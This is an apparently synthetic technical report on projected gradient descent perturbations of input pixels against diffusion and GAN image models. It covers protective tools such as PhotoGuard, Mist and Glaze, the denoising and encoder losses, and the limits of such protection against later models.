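# Projected gradient descent on the input pixels of generative image models

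## The model, the loss and the gradient with respect to pixels

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative method for raising or lowering a quantity under a constraint. Each iteration takes a step along the gradient (the quantity's rate of change with respect to each variable) and then moves the result back inside an allowed set. When engineers train a neural network, the variables are the network's weights. In PGD on input pixels, the weights stay fixed and the variables are the pixels of one image, which each change by at most a small budget ε until the network handles that image badly. The change added to the clean image is called the perturbation, δ. Researchers developed the technique on classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Attacks on generative models, which produce and edit pictures, came later. By 2020 researchers were attacking generative adversarial networks, an earlier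 family of image generators, to stop people from manipulating photographs with them. Since 2023 the main target has been diffusion models, which build a picture out of random noise.

Most people who apply projected gradient descent to an image's pixels are trying to protect the image. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) were concerned about people who download a stranger's photograph and doctor it with an off-the-shelf model. They proposed that the owner perturb the photograph before posting it, so that the edit comes out unrealistic. They expected only to make such editing harder, since people could already use Photoshop. *Adversarial Example Does Good*, by Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), is meant to help painters whose work other people collect online and use to teach a model their style.

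The vocabulary comes from computer security and can be misleading. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) calls an attack adversarial if the attacker cannot change the model's parameters and crafts the model's inputs instead, and a backdoor attack if the attacker tampers with training. By that definition, the image owner is the attacker, and the target is the model user, whose edit or fine-tuning fails.

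### Autoencoders, noise and the denoising loss

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder E compresses an image x into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z = E(x), and the decoder D turns the latent back into an image that should look like the original. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work on which Stable Diffusion is based, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) used an encoder that divides height and width by a factor f. With f = 8 and four numbers per position, a 512 × 512 colour picture of 786,432 values shrinks to a 64 × 64 latent of 16,384. They trained the pair with a perceptual loss, which compares pictures by the features another network extracts from them, and an adversarial loss, which penalises patches that look artificial. The aim was to discard only detail that the eye does not notice. The encoder can still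 respond to changes the eye misses. PhotoGuard, a method by Salman and colleagues, finds faint perturbations that bring a photograph's latent close to that of a plain grey image.

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that most later work builds on. It has a forward process with nothing to learn in it, which adds Gaussian noise to an image over T = 1,000 steps until almost no image remains. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because a formula jumps straight to step t:

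xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·n, with aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

Here n is a freshly drawn array of random noise. As t grows, aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and bₜ rises correspondingly. (Diffusion papers usually write the noise as ε, but the attack literature uses ε for the budget, so this report uses n.) A network takes the noisy image xₜ and the step number t and outputs an estimate n̂ of the noise. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network whose output here has the same shape as its input. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and goes backwards through the steps. At each step it subtracts a scaled copy of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little new noise.

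The denoising loss measures how far off the estimate is:

L = ‖n̂(xₜ, t; w) − n‖²

where w stands for the weights. The difference inside the bars, predicted noise minus true noise, is the denoising residual, and the loss is its squared length. Training lowers the average of L over many images, steps and noise draws. Ho and colleagues reached this form by deriving a bound on the likelihood of the data and then throwing away the weighting that the derivation attached to each step. That was a choice made on results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their FID (a distance between generated and real pictures, lower being better) was 13.51 with the weighting and 3.17 without it. Dropping it makes steps with very little noise count for less.

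Some models predict something other than the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why predicting the clean image is mathematically equivalent. The network receives xₜ, so an estimate of either the noise or the clean image determines an estimate of the other. The error in the implied clean image is the denoising residual times −bₜ/aₜ. A loss on the clean image therefore weights the steps differently from a loss on the noise, but its gradient at any one step has the same direction.

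A latent diffusion model does all of this to latents. The encoder runs first, the noise goes onto z, and the loss becomes

L = ‖n̂(zₜ, t, c; w) − n‖², with zₜ = aₜ·E(x) + bₜ·n

The extra input c is the text prompt, which a text encoder has turned into a sequence of vectors. Cross-attention layers in the U-Net mix these vectors into the latent by giving each position a weighted average of them, with larger weights on the vectors that match that position best. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first, then trained the diffusion model in the autoencoder's fixed latent space, and they pointed out that one autoencoder can be reused for many diffusion models.

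That reuse is convenient for an image owner, since many models share one encoder. But developers do replace it. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the autoencoder's reconstruction quality limits the quality of what the diffusion model can generate, so developers have a continuing reason to improve it. *SDXL* (2023) kept the architecture of the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder but retrained it from scratch, with a batch size of 256 instead of 9. The FLUX models have their own autoencoder with 16 latent channels. An image owner always computes a perturbation from the gradients of a particular model, called the surrogate, and the model user may well have a different one.

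### How an image gets into the model

A perturbation can act only along the path that the image takes, and there are three common paths.

Image-to-image editing starts generation from an existing picture. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) took a rough input, such as a few coloured strokes, added noise up to an intermediate time t₀ between 0 and 1, and ran the denoising from there. A larger t₀ gives a more realistic result that resembles the input less. They found 0.3 to 0.6 suitable for reasonable inputs; at t₀ = 1 the output is a random sample. With a latent model, the user encodes the picture, adds noise to the latent, denoises it under a prompt and decodes the result. The noise also covers the owner's perturbation, so a higher t₀ reduces the perturbation's influence on the result. Inpainting adds a mask that marks which parts may change. In one of Salman and colleagues' examples,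 the picture shows two men watching tennis, the mask protects only their heads, and the prompt describes a wedding.

Fine-tuning uses the picture as training data. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) labelled three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, with "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little prior meaning for the model. They then continued ordinary training on those images, updating all the layers to lower the diffusion loss. A second loss term, computed on dogs the model had generated itself, preserved its ability to generate other dogs. For Stable Diffusion, training took about 1,000 iterations, or about five minutes on one A100 graphics card, and afterwards the user could ask for "a [V] dog" in any setting. A lighter variant, textual inversion, leaves the weights unchanged and learns only the vector for a new word. Liang and colleagues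 tested their protection against it with groups of five images. DreamBooth changes the weights as it trains on the perturbed pictures, so by the end the model differs somewhat from the frozen one the owner used to compute δ.

In-context editing needs no training by the user. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens and lets each token draw on the others through attention. The frozen FLUX autoencoder encodes the reference picture, and the model appends the resulting tokens to those of the picture being generated, with a position offset to distinguish the two sets. The user describes the edit in words. The model can place a character in a new scene from a single reference picture, while DreamBooth needs several pictures and a training run.

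Kontext adds noise only to the picture being generated. The reference tokens enter clean, so there is no t₀ at which noise would hide a perturbation to the reference. The training loss also differs from that of the older models. Kontext mixes latent and noise linearly, zₜ = (1 − t)·z + t·n, and learns to predict the velocity n − z. Multiplying the velocity error by 1 − t gives the noise error, so this loss is closely related to the noise-prediction loss. But z is the latent of the desired output, and the reference image affects the loss only as a condition, through attention. An owner who copies a method from the older models, where the protected picture itself was noised, is therefore optimising along the wrong path.

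### Training and attack side by side

Ho and colleagues' training procedure takes four moves: pick an image, pick a step t at random, draw noise n, and change the weights a little in the direction that lowers L. Liang and colleagues' attack keeps the loss and the random draws, and changes the final move:

training: w ← w − η·∇L with respect to w, for many images x

attack: x ← x + α·sign(∇L with respect to x), for one fixed w

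The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the step size α sets how far each attack step moves the pixels. Software that can train the model can also run the attack, because backpropagation already carries derivatives from the loss back through the network, and the attack only has to continue them to the input. In a latent diffusion model, the derivatives go from the residual through the noise predictor, are scaled by aₜ at the point where noise was added, and then pass through the encoder to the pixels. The attacker needs the weights of both networks to compute these derivatives, which is why published attacks of this kind start from open models.

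The word "descent" remains in the name for historical reasons even when the attacker raises a loss. Some attacks do lower one, such as PhotoGuard, which minimizes the distance between the image's latent and a chosen target. The two kinds of update differ only in the sign in front of α.

### The PGD update

Written for the perturbation, one iteration that raises the loss is

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

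and a second clip then keeps every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. The gradient is the one with respect to the pixels. In the form that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, which the code library *Torchattacks* (2020) reproduces, the search starts from a random point inside the budget; many attacks on diffusion models start from δ = 0.

The first clip is the projection. The allowed set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all perturbations whose entries are at most ε in absolute value, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines the projection as the nearest point of that ball. Because the ball is a box with one interval per pixel value, clipping each entry of the perturbation to [−ε, ε] gives the nearest point. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) uses this norm because it is easy to understand, since ε is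 the most that any pixel value can change in any colour channel. The same work includes the second clip in the projection, because no valid image has a pixel brighter than white. Scale is a common source of error. Ho and colleagues feed their network pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes ε and α twice as large as on the 0 to 1 scale.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the sizes of the derivatives, but it suits a budget that limits each pixel value separately. For a small step d, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢdᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative for pixel value i. If no dᵢ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest when every dᵢ has size α and the sign of gᵢ, and it then equals α Σ|gᵢ|. In this sense, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls the signed gradient the steepest direction under the ℓ∞ norm. Under a limit on the total squared change,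 the steepest direction would be the plain gradient.

The difference between a signed step and one proportional to the gradient is large for images. Suppose one pixel value has a derivative of 0.48 and a thousand others have 0.01 each, with α = 0.02. The signed step raises the loss by about 0.21. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.02, raises it by about 0.014, because the thousand pixel values with small derivatives hardly move. Taking the sign also makes the step independent of the gradient's overall size, and Liang and colleagues say they use it to control that scale. The drawback is that a pixel value whose derivative is almost zero moves as far as every other, even though the derivative's sign may be an accident of the noise draw.

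PGD extends the earlier fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), FGSM is quick and computes one gradient, while PGD computes a new gradient after every step and produces stronger attacks. Recomputing the gradient helps because the direction that raises the loss changes as the pixels change.

### A one-pixel example

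In this example, the image is one pixel with value x = 0.5. The encoder doubles it, so the latent is z = 2x = 1. The noising step is zₜ = 0.8z + 0.6n, where the noise draw is n = 1. The coefficients satisfy 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and in Ho and colleagues' schedule they occur a little after step 200 of 1,000. The noise predictor has a single weight w = 0.5 and outputs w·zₜ.

The noised latent is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the predicted noise is 0.7. The residual is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and the loss is 0.09. Both gradients start from twice the residual:

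with respect to the weight: 2 × (−0.3) × 1.4 = −0.84

with respect to the pixel: 2 × (−0.3) × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = −0.48

The last three factors of the pixel gradient come from the noise predictor, the noising step and the encoder, in the order backpropagation reaches them.

Training moves the weight against its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 0.5 to 0.584, the prediction improves to about 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.033. The attack leaves w at 0.5 and moves the pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign. Let the step size α be 0.02 and the budget ε be 0.03 (about 5.1/255 and 7.7/255), so the pixel must stay between 0.47 and 0.53. The gradient's sign is −1, so the first step moves x from 0.5 to 0.48. The gradient there is about −0.51, still negative, so the next step would move x to 0.46, which is outside the budget, and the projection sets it to 0.47.

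| | Pixel x | Latent z | Noised latent zₜ | Predicted noise | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.400 | 0.700 | −0.300 | 0.090 |
| After step 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.368 | 0.684 | −0.316 | 0.100 |
| After step 2 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.352 | 0.676 | −0.324 | 0.105 |

The prediction was already below the true noise of 1, and darkening the pixel shrinks the latent, which lowers the prediction further. More iterations would change nothing, since each would push the pixel below 0.47 and the projection would return it to that value.

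The toy example is easier than a real case in two ways. Its gradient keeps the same sign over the whole allowed range, so a single FGSM step of 0.03 would have reached the same place. In a deep network with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the signs change along the way, so it is worth recomputing the gradient at each step. The toy example also fixes the noise n at 1, whereas the model user's software will draw noise that the image owner cannot know in advance.

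## How this differs from attacking a classifier

A classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The same picture gets the same scores every time. An attacker knows the right label beforehand and succeeds if the classifier gives any other label as its answer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes can be enough to change a classifier's answer. The effects of a signed step add up across all the pixel values, so the total grows with the size of the picture, while the limit on each value stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The paper's one-step method, FGSM, made a simple classifier of handwritten digits misclassify 99.9% of test images. It changed pixel values by as much as a quarter of the range from black to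 white, though people could still read the digits.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the attack as finding the perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball that maximises the loss for the correct label. A classifier's decision boundaries divide the space of all images by label. The ℓ∞ ball is a small box centred on the original image, and an attack is possible if part of that box lies across a boundary. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

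When PGD is used to attack a classifier, it usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With ten labels, if that probability is below 1/10, some other label must have a higher one. A loss above ln 10, about 2.3, therefore guarantees a wrong answer, so the attacker can often tell from the loss alone that the attack has succeeded.

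### Face editors: a picture instead of a label

Attacks on generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an intermediate case. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) attacked GANs that edit faces. Such a network takes a photograph x and an instruction c, such as blond hair, and produces the edited photograph G(x, c) in one pass. The aim was to damage the edit so badly that nobody would believe it, whereas earlier attacks on variational autoencoders tried to turn the output into a picture of something else.

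A generative model's output has no correct label, so the attacker has to choose what counts as failure. Ruiz and colleagues tried pushing the output towards a black picture, a white picture or random noise, and also pushing it as far as possible from the edit that the clean photograph would have produced. On StarGAN, a network that changes hair colour, gender and age, the last method moved the output by an L2 distance of 1.57, compared with 0.34 for the black target and 0.69 for the white one. This was predictable, since they also scored the attacks by distance from the normal edit. In another experiment, they made the network return the photograph unedited. Both methods stop the edit, but the second leaves an ordinary picture of the person instead of an obviously ruined one.

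Attackers of classifiers have a similar choice, but fewer options. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call an attack targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and non-targeted if any wrong answer will do. In both cases, the answer comes from a fixed list of labels. For a generative model, the target can be any picture or any latent. Salman and colleagues, for example, use the latent of a grey image as the target.

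Damage to an image can also be slight or severe, so success is a matter of degree. Ruiz and colleagues counted an edit as disrupted when the L2 distance exceeded 0.05, a level above which they found the distortions very noticeable. They disrupted every StarGAN edit but only 34.9% of edits by GANimation, a network that changes facial expressions. Doubling the perturbation budget raised the GANimation figure to 93.9%. A different threshold could change all of these percentages.

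The owner of a photograph also does not know whether someone will use GANimation to add a smile or close the eyes. Ruiz and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one instruction disrupted 68.7% of edits with that instruction and 45.7% of edits with a different one. Switching to another instruction at every step of the attack disrupted 75.6% of edits, more than when the perturbation was computed for the correct instruction alone. This works because GANimation has a fixed set of instructions to cycle through, unlike a model that accepts any text prompt.

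### The loss becomes an average

A face editor of this kind gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker can compute the loss exactly. The denoising loss of a diffusion model depends on the step t and the noise n, and the attacker wants it to be high on average over both. The attacker can't compute that average exactly, so Liang and colleagues estimate its gradient at each iteration from one new random draw of t and n.

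The one-pixel example shows that a single draw can mislead the attack. With n fixed at 1, darkening the pixel from 0.50 to 0.47 raised the loss. In general, the residual is 0.8x − 0.7n. If n comes from a standard normal distribution, the average loss is 0.64x² + 0.49, so darkening the pixel lowers it from 0.650 to 0.631. The attack should have brightened the pixel to 0.53, where the average loss is 0.670. At the clean value, about 72% of draws give a gradient with the right sign. An attack that draws a new n at each iteration will therefore tend to move the pixel in the right direction, although some steps will go the wrong way.

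The loss printed during an attack is therefore a poor guide to progress. It may jump because the software drew a harder step t, even if δ has not improved. To find out whether the perturbation has raised the loss, the owner has to compare the average loss of the clean and perturbed images over the same set of draws, preferably draws that the attack did not use. Restarting the attack and comparing the final losses, as Mądry and colleagues did, is informative only if those losses are averaged in the same way.

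### A stand-in for the damage

Even the exact average of the denoising loss would not measure what the image's owner wants, which is for an edit to look wrong or an imitation to fail. For the face editors, Ruiz and colleagues could run PGD on the same distance they used to score the result. Doing this with a diffusion model would mean differentiating through the many denoising steps of a whole generation, so attackers often optimize a quantity that takes less computation.

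Liang and colleagues justify using the denoising loss by arguing that a model will be unable to extract the content or style of a perturbed image to which it gives a low probability p(x + δ). They cannot compute p, so they use an upper bound B on −log p, from which the training loss is derived. Training lowers B, which works because a low B guarantees a high p. When the attack raises B, however, the image may have become less probable, or the bound may only have become looser. A ten-label classifier must be wrong once its loss exceeds 2.3, but the denoising loss has no such threshold, and a higher loss need not mean more protection.

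### Grading the result

The owner therefore has to look at generated pictures, or at scores computed from them, and the scores need a baseline. When Liang and colleagues taught a model new words from clean pictures of aeroplanes, the pictures it generated had an FID of 39.22 from the originals. Perturbing the training pictures raised this to 169.67. The baseline of 39.22 is well above zero because the model imitates even clean pictures imperfectly. Recall, another score they computed, did not consistently rise or fall, which they attributed to the fact that it measures how varied the generated pictures are.

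Salman and colleagues compared edits of perturbed photographs with edits of the clean ones, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. They also tested random noise of the same strength. The average score was 0.75 for noise, 0.58 for their encoder attack and 0.50 for an attack on the whole generation process, with standard deviations of around 0.1 over 60 edits. The targeted perturbations clearly change the edits more than noise does, but the ranges overlap, so no single score separates a protected photograph from an unprotected one.

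What counts as enough damage also depends on the owner's purpose. After the encoder attack, the photograph of two men watching tennis still turned into two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. That is good enough for someone who wants viewers to notice the manipulation, but of little use to someone who does not want to appear in the scene at all. Artistic style is even harder to score. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) declined to define it formally. They counted an imitation as successful if a human observer would recognise the artist's style, and had people compare pairs of pictures.

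### What the owner cannot know

Wiyatno and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. That access is enough to compute a classifier's output for a given picture, but a diffusion model's output also depends on the prompt, the mask, the random seed and the sampler (the procedure that carries out the denoising steps). The model user chooses all of these after the owner has published the picture.

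An image's owner can average the attack over guesses about what the user will ask for, as Ruiz and colleagues did with facial expressions, or target a part of the model that the prompt doesn't affect. The encoder is the obvious candidate, since it processes the image before the prompt or seed has any influence.

When the target is fine-tuning, the person perturbing the images also doesn't know what training software the user will run. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze, a program artists use to perturb their work, protected well when they fine-tuned with a script from its developers, but much less well when they used a standard public script that had not been designed to defeat it. The scripts differed mainly in the library, the model and the training settings.

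### From a test-time attack to poisoned training data

When the model user fine-tunes on the perturbed picture, the attack becomes data poisoning, in which one party tampers with the examples that another party's model learns from. The owner wants the training to go wrong, and the harm has to appear in pictures the model generates afterwards. Truong and colleagues' distinction between adversarial and backdoor attacks fits this case poorly, because the owner supplies training data but cannot change the weights directly.

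A perturbation computed against a fixed network can poison a different model that trains on the perturbed images. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tests this on face recognition, which is still a classification task. It uses a pretrained network to push photographs of certain people towards wrong identities, with a budget of 8/255. After training on those photographs, the recogniser's accuracy on the protected people was 8%. The attack did not need to simulate the training run. The same method may not work on a diffusion model, since fine-tuning does not teach it to assign identities.

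### The protector moves first

The security vocabulary is misleading in face recognition too. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) follows the poisoning literature in calling a person who perturbs photographs the "attacker" and the company that trains a face recogniser on those photographs the "defender", although the company is invading someone's privacy.

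The two sides also act in a different order. When someone attacks a working classifier, its developers have already committed to a model, so the attacker can keep trying until something works. An image owner has to choose δ first and can't change it once somebody has downloaded the picture, while the downloader can still choose the model and the processing.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with two tools for perturbing photographs, Fawkes and LowKey. An ordinary recogniser made errors on 55 to 77% of clean test pictures of people who had used the tools, compared with 8% for people who had not. They then ran the public tools on other people's faces and trained the recogniser on both the original and perturbed pictures, and the protection disappeared. A company can also wait for a newer recogniser. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, which was released in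 March 2021 and trained without knowledge of the attack.

Updating the tool does not protect pictures that were perturbed with an earlier version. A later version of Fawkes fooled one recogniser every time, but when half of a person's photographs carried the new perturbation and half the old one, the recogniser's error rate was 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, since a defence against the perturbation that is discovered later works on every picture collected earlier. A perturbation would have to fool all future models to give lasting protection.

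Hönig and colleagues apply the argument to artists, who cannot control which training methods people will use on their work. After they reported their findings to the makers of Glaze, the makers released a new version that resisted the specific methods the researchers had used. That version cannot protect paintings that someone has already downloaded.

The argument is stronger against lasting protection than against temporary protection. A perturbation that spoils edits for a year may be worth adding to a photograph that will interest people for a month. But getting round it by waiting takes no effort, and a user may defeat it just by installing a newer model for unrelated reasons. Salman and colleagues proposed that the companies developing diffusion models should provide and support the protection. Where those companies cooperate, the developers of later models would then be helping the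 owner.

### What carries over

Both attacks use an ℓ∞ ball and signed steps. Liang and colleagues also use the same total budget, 8/255, that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes add up across many input values. This also helps the image owner, because a 512 × 512 colour picture has about a thousand times as many pixel values as one of the handwritten digits they used.

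The attack still works best with gradients from the user's own model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Seven steps of PGD with its own gradients cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on clean pictures. An image owner who computes δ on a surrogate also risks a weaker attack, and is less likely to find out because they usually can't see the user's results.

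| | Classifier | GAN face editor | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meaning of failure** | A wrong label | The attacker's choice | The attacker's choice |
| **Loss** | Exact | Exact | An average, estimated from random draws |
| **Link between loss and success** | A high enough loss guarantees a wrong label | The loss can be the score itself | Often a stand-in, with no guarantee |
| **Result** | Yes or no | Graded, with a chosen threshold | Graded, against a baseline |
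| **Unknown when computing δ, even with the weights** | Nothing that affects the label | The instruction, from a fixed set | Prompt, mask, seed, sampler, any fine-tuning |
| **Usual purpose of the perturbation** | To cause an error | To protect a photograph | To protect a photograph or artwork |
| **Who moves second** | The attacker | The model user | The model user |
| **Method** | ℓ∞ ball, signed steps | The same | The same |

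## Attacking the autoencoder

The encoder is the part of a latent diffusion model that takes the least compute to attack, because a loss on the latent involves neither the noise predictor nor a prompt. Such attacks predate latent diffusion. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent value and draws the latent from that distribution. They also attacked VAE-GANs, which add a second network during training to make reconstructions look more realistic. In their scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of pictures. An attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten online, the sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request for money.

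Kos and colleagues tried three losses. For the classifier attack, they froze the autoencoder, trained a small classifier to predict labels from latents, and changed the picture until the classifier predicted the label they wanted. For the VAE-loss attack, they compared the decoder's output with the reconstruction of a target picture, which meant running the decoder at every step. The latent attack used only the encoder and reduced the distance between the perturbed picture's latent and a target latent. In all three attacks, they added a penalty for the size of the perturbation to the loss and minimised the sum with the Adam optimiser, without using projection.

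On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifier attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed digits to 2% or less, but the decoder often drew the wrong digit. When the target was a 4, the classifier recognized none of the reconstructions as 4s, and most looked like 5s. With the latent attack, which aimed at the average latent of all the training 4s, it recognized between 54% and 100% as 4s, depending on the original digit. Kos and colleagues think the problem was the classifier, which confidently labelled latents unlike any in the training data that the decoder could not turn into a plausible picture.

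The VAE-loss attack did about as well as the latent attack on MNIST but took about three times as long (734 seconds for a thousand pictures, against 236). On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the latent attack produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with about five for the VAE loss. The classifier attack was ineffective there at every penalty weight tested. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the VAE loss gave slightly better results than the latent attack, with a smaller perturbation.

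The penalty did not always keep the perturbation faint. In a sample of twelve perturbed house numbers, two already looked like zeros before encoding. A small enough hard limit on the perturbation's size prevents this.

### PhotoGuard's encoder attack

The encoder attack in PhotoGuard is a latent attack on Stable Diffusion with a hard budget. Salman and colleagues choose a target picture y, such as plain grey, and run PGD as follows:

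1. Encode the target once, z* = E(y), and set δ = 0.
2. Encode the perturbed photograph and compute the squared distance S = ‖E(x + δ) − z*‖².
3. Backpropagate S through the encoder to get its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Take a signed step down and project: δ ← clip(δ − α·sign(∇S), −ε, ε). Keep every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

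The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has an error in one line. Each iteration subtracts the accumulated δ from the image that earlier iterations have already changed. If the gradient keeps its sign, a pixel value moves by α, then 2α, 3α and 4α, for a total of 10α after four iterations, so clipping δ does not keep the image within the budget. The equation in the main text applies the limit correctly because it defines δ as the difference from the clean photograph.

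Take the one-pixel encoder from earlier, z = 2x. Suppose the photograph is x = 0.5, with latent 1, and the target is a darker pixel of 0.2, with latent 0.4. S starts at 0.36 and its gradient is positive, so the attack darkens the pixel. With the same α of 0.02 and ε of 0.03, x moves to 0.48 and then to 0.47, the lowest value ε allows. The latent ends at 0.94 and S at about 0.29.

The pixel and the latent have each moved only a tenth of the way to the target. An encoder that multiplied by 20 instead of 2 would give the same fraction, because the target latent would be farther away too. The attack works well only if the encoder responds more strongly to δ than to ordinary differences between pictures. A one-pixel linear encoder cannot do that, but a deep network with hundreds of thousands of inputs can. The gradient shows which combinations of small changes the network responds to most.

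Unlike the denoising loss, S does not depend on a randomly drawn step or noise. The attacker can use the encoder's mean as the latent, as Kos and colleagues did. When they sampled latents instead, most reconstructions changed little and the attack generally still worked. A falling S therefore reliably indicates that the latent is approaching the target, but no value of S guarantees a bad edit, and the same is true of the denoising loss.

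The untargeted version pushes the latent away from its clean value:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²), −ε, ε)

This version cannot start from δ = 0, because the distance there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Starting from a random δ within the budget avoids this. In the one-pixel example, brightening and darkening the pixel by 0.03 both move the latent by 0.06, so the random start decides the direction.

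Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted latent attack, but it normally failed to produce a reasonable picture because the latent distance can grow without limit. When changes to the picture are penalized rather than capped, a large enough gain in latent distance can outweigh any amount of damage to the picture. Projection prevents this by keeping the pixels inside the ℓ∞ ball. However, the owner still can't control where the latent goes, and a latent far from the clean one may still be a good place for an edit to start.

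### Why the edit can still follow the prompt

S does not depend on the user's prompt, seed or sampler, and each iteration requires only one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. The same kind of attack applies to transformer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which also have an encoder.

However, the attack does not change the prompt, so the model combines a misleading latent with a correct instruction. That is why the two men watching tennis still ended up in wedding suits. Salman and colleagues expected this. Their second attack targets the generation process and suppresses the prompt as well, but it needs much more memory.

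How much this matters depends on what the user wants from the photograph. For example, Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to turn a white cow on a beach into a black one. It produced a realistic black cow in a similar scene from the clean photograph, but could not produce a realistic variation from the perturbed one. A user who only wants a picture of a black cow on a beach doesn't need the photograph, so its owner has lost nothing.

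### Mist and the choice of target

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, a short preprint that they describe as unfinished, call the encoder loss the "textural" loss, because the resulting perturbation looks like a watermark in the background. (The preprint also prints "textual" in places, but the loss has nothing to do with text.) They call the denoising loss the "semantic" loss. Their method combines the two by maximising

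w·L − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖

where L is the denoising loss and w sets its weight. At each iteration, the software draws a step t and noise n, computes L, adds the latent distance with a minus sign, and takes one signed step up.

The default w is 10,000, but the two terms have different scales, so this does not make the denoising loss 10,000 times as important. The step uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so where the two terms' derivatives have opposite signs, the larger one determines which way the pixel value moves and the smaller one has no effect. Liang and Wu suspected this kind of interference when their results did not change steadily with w. At the default weight, the combined loss did more damage than either loss alone after DreamBooth, but less than either after textual inversion.

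Mist also uses the plain distance where PhotoGuard uses the squared one. In an encoder attack on its own, this does not change a signed step, because the two gradients point in the same direction. When the distance is added to another loss, the choice affects the balance between the two terms. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the latent shrinks as the latent approaches the target, while that of the plain distance stays the same size.

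The effect of the attack also depends on the target picture. Liang and Wu ran the encoder attack on Van Gogh paintings with four different targets, used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the results, and measured the FID between the generated pictures and the source paintings. With clean paintings the FID was 274. A plain black target raised it to 326, a photograph of sculpture in the Sistine Chapel to 380, a dense repeating pattern of the word "MIST" to 393, and a photograph of a building to 498. When they cropped and resized the paintings before training, the clean baseline was 280, the building's FID fell to 321, and the repeating pattern had the highest at 354.

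Liang and Wu suggest that a black picture has too little content to mislead the model, that high contrast strengthens the attack, and that repetition helps it survive cropping. The first suggestion fits the way the attack works. If the budget stops the latent short of the target, a plain target may only wash the photograph out, while a strong pattern can leave visible traces. The other two suggestions are based on four pictures, and the scores don't always agree. The Sistine photograph was a stronger attack than the repeating pattern when judged by precision, another measure of how closely the generated pictures resemble the originals, where a lower score means a stronger attack (0.02 compared with 0.26). Liang and Wu did not test PhotoGuard's grey target, but it is as plain as the black one, so an owner has reason to try a patterned target first.

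### Is the autoencoder the weak part?

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attribute the vulnerability of latent diffusion models to the encoder. In one of their tests, with a budget of 16/255, lightly edited clean pictures had an FID of 166. Perturbing the pictures with the denoising loss raised it to 297. PhotoGuard, which targets the encoder, raised it to 375, and Mist, which combines an encoder loss with the denoising loss, raised it to 372. Targeting the encoder therefore did more damage than using the denoising loss alone, and combining the two brought no visible gain.

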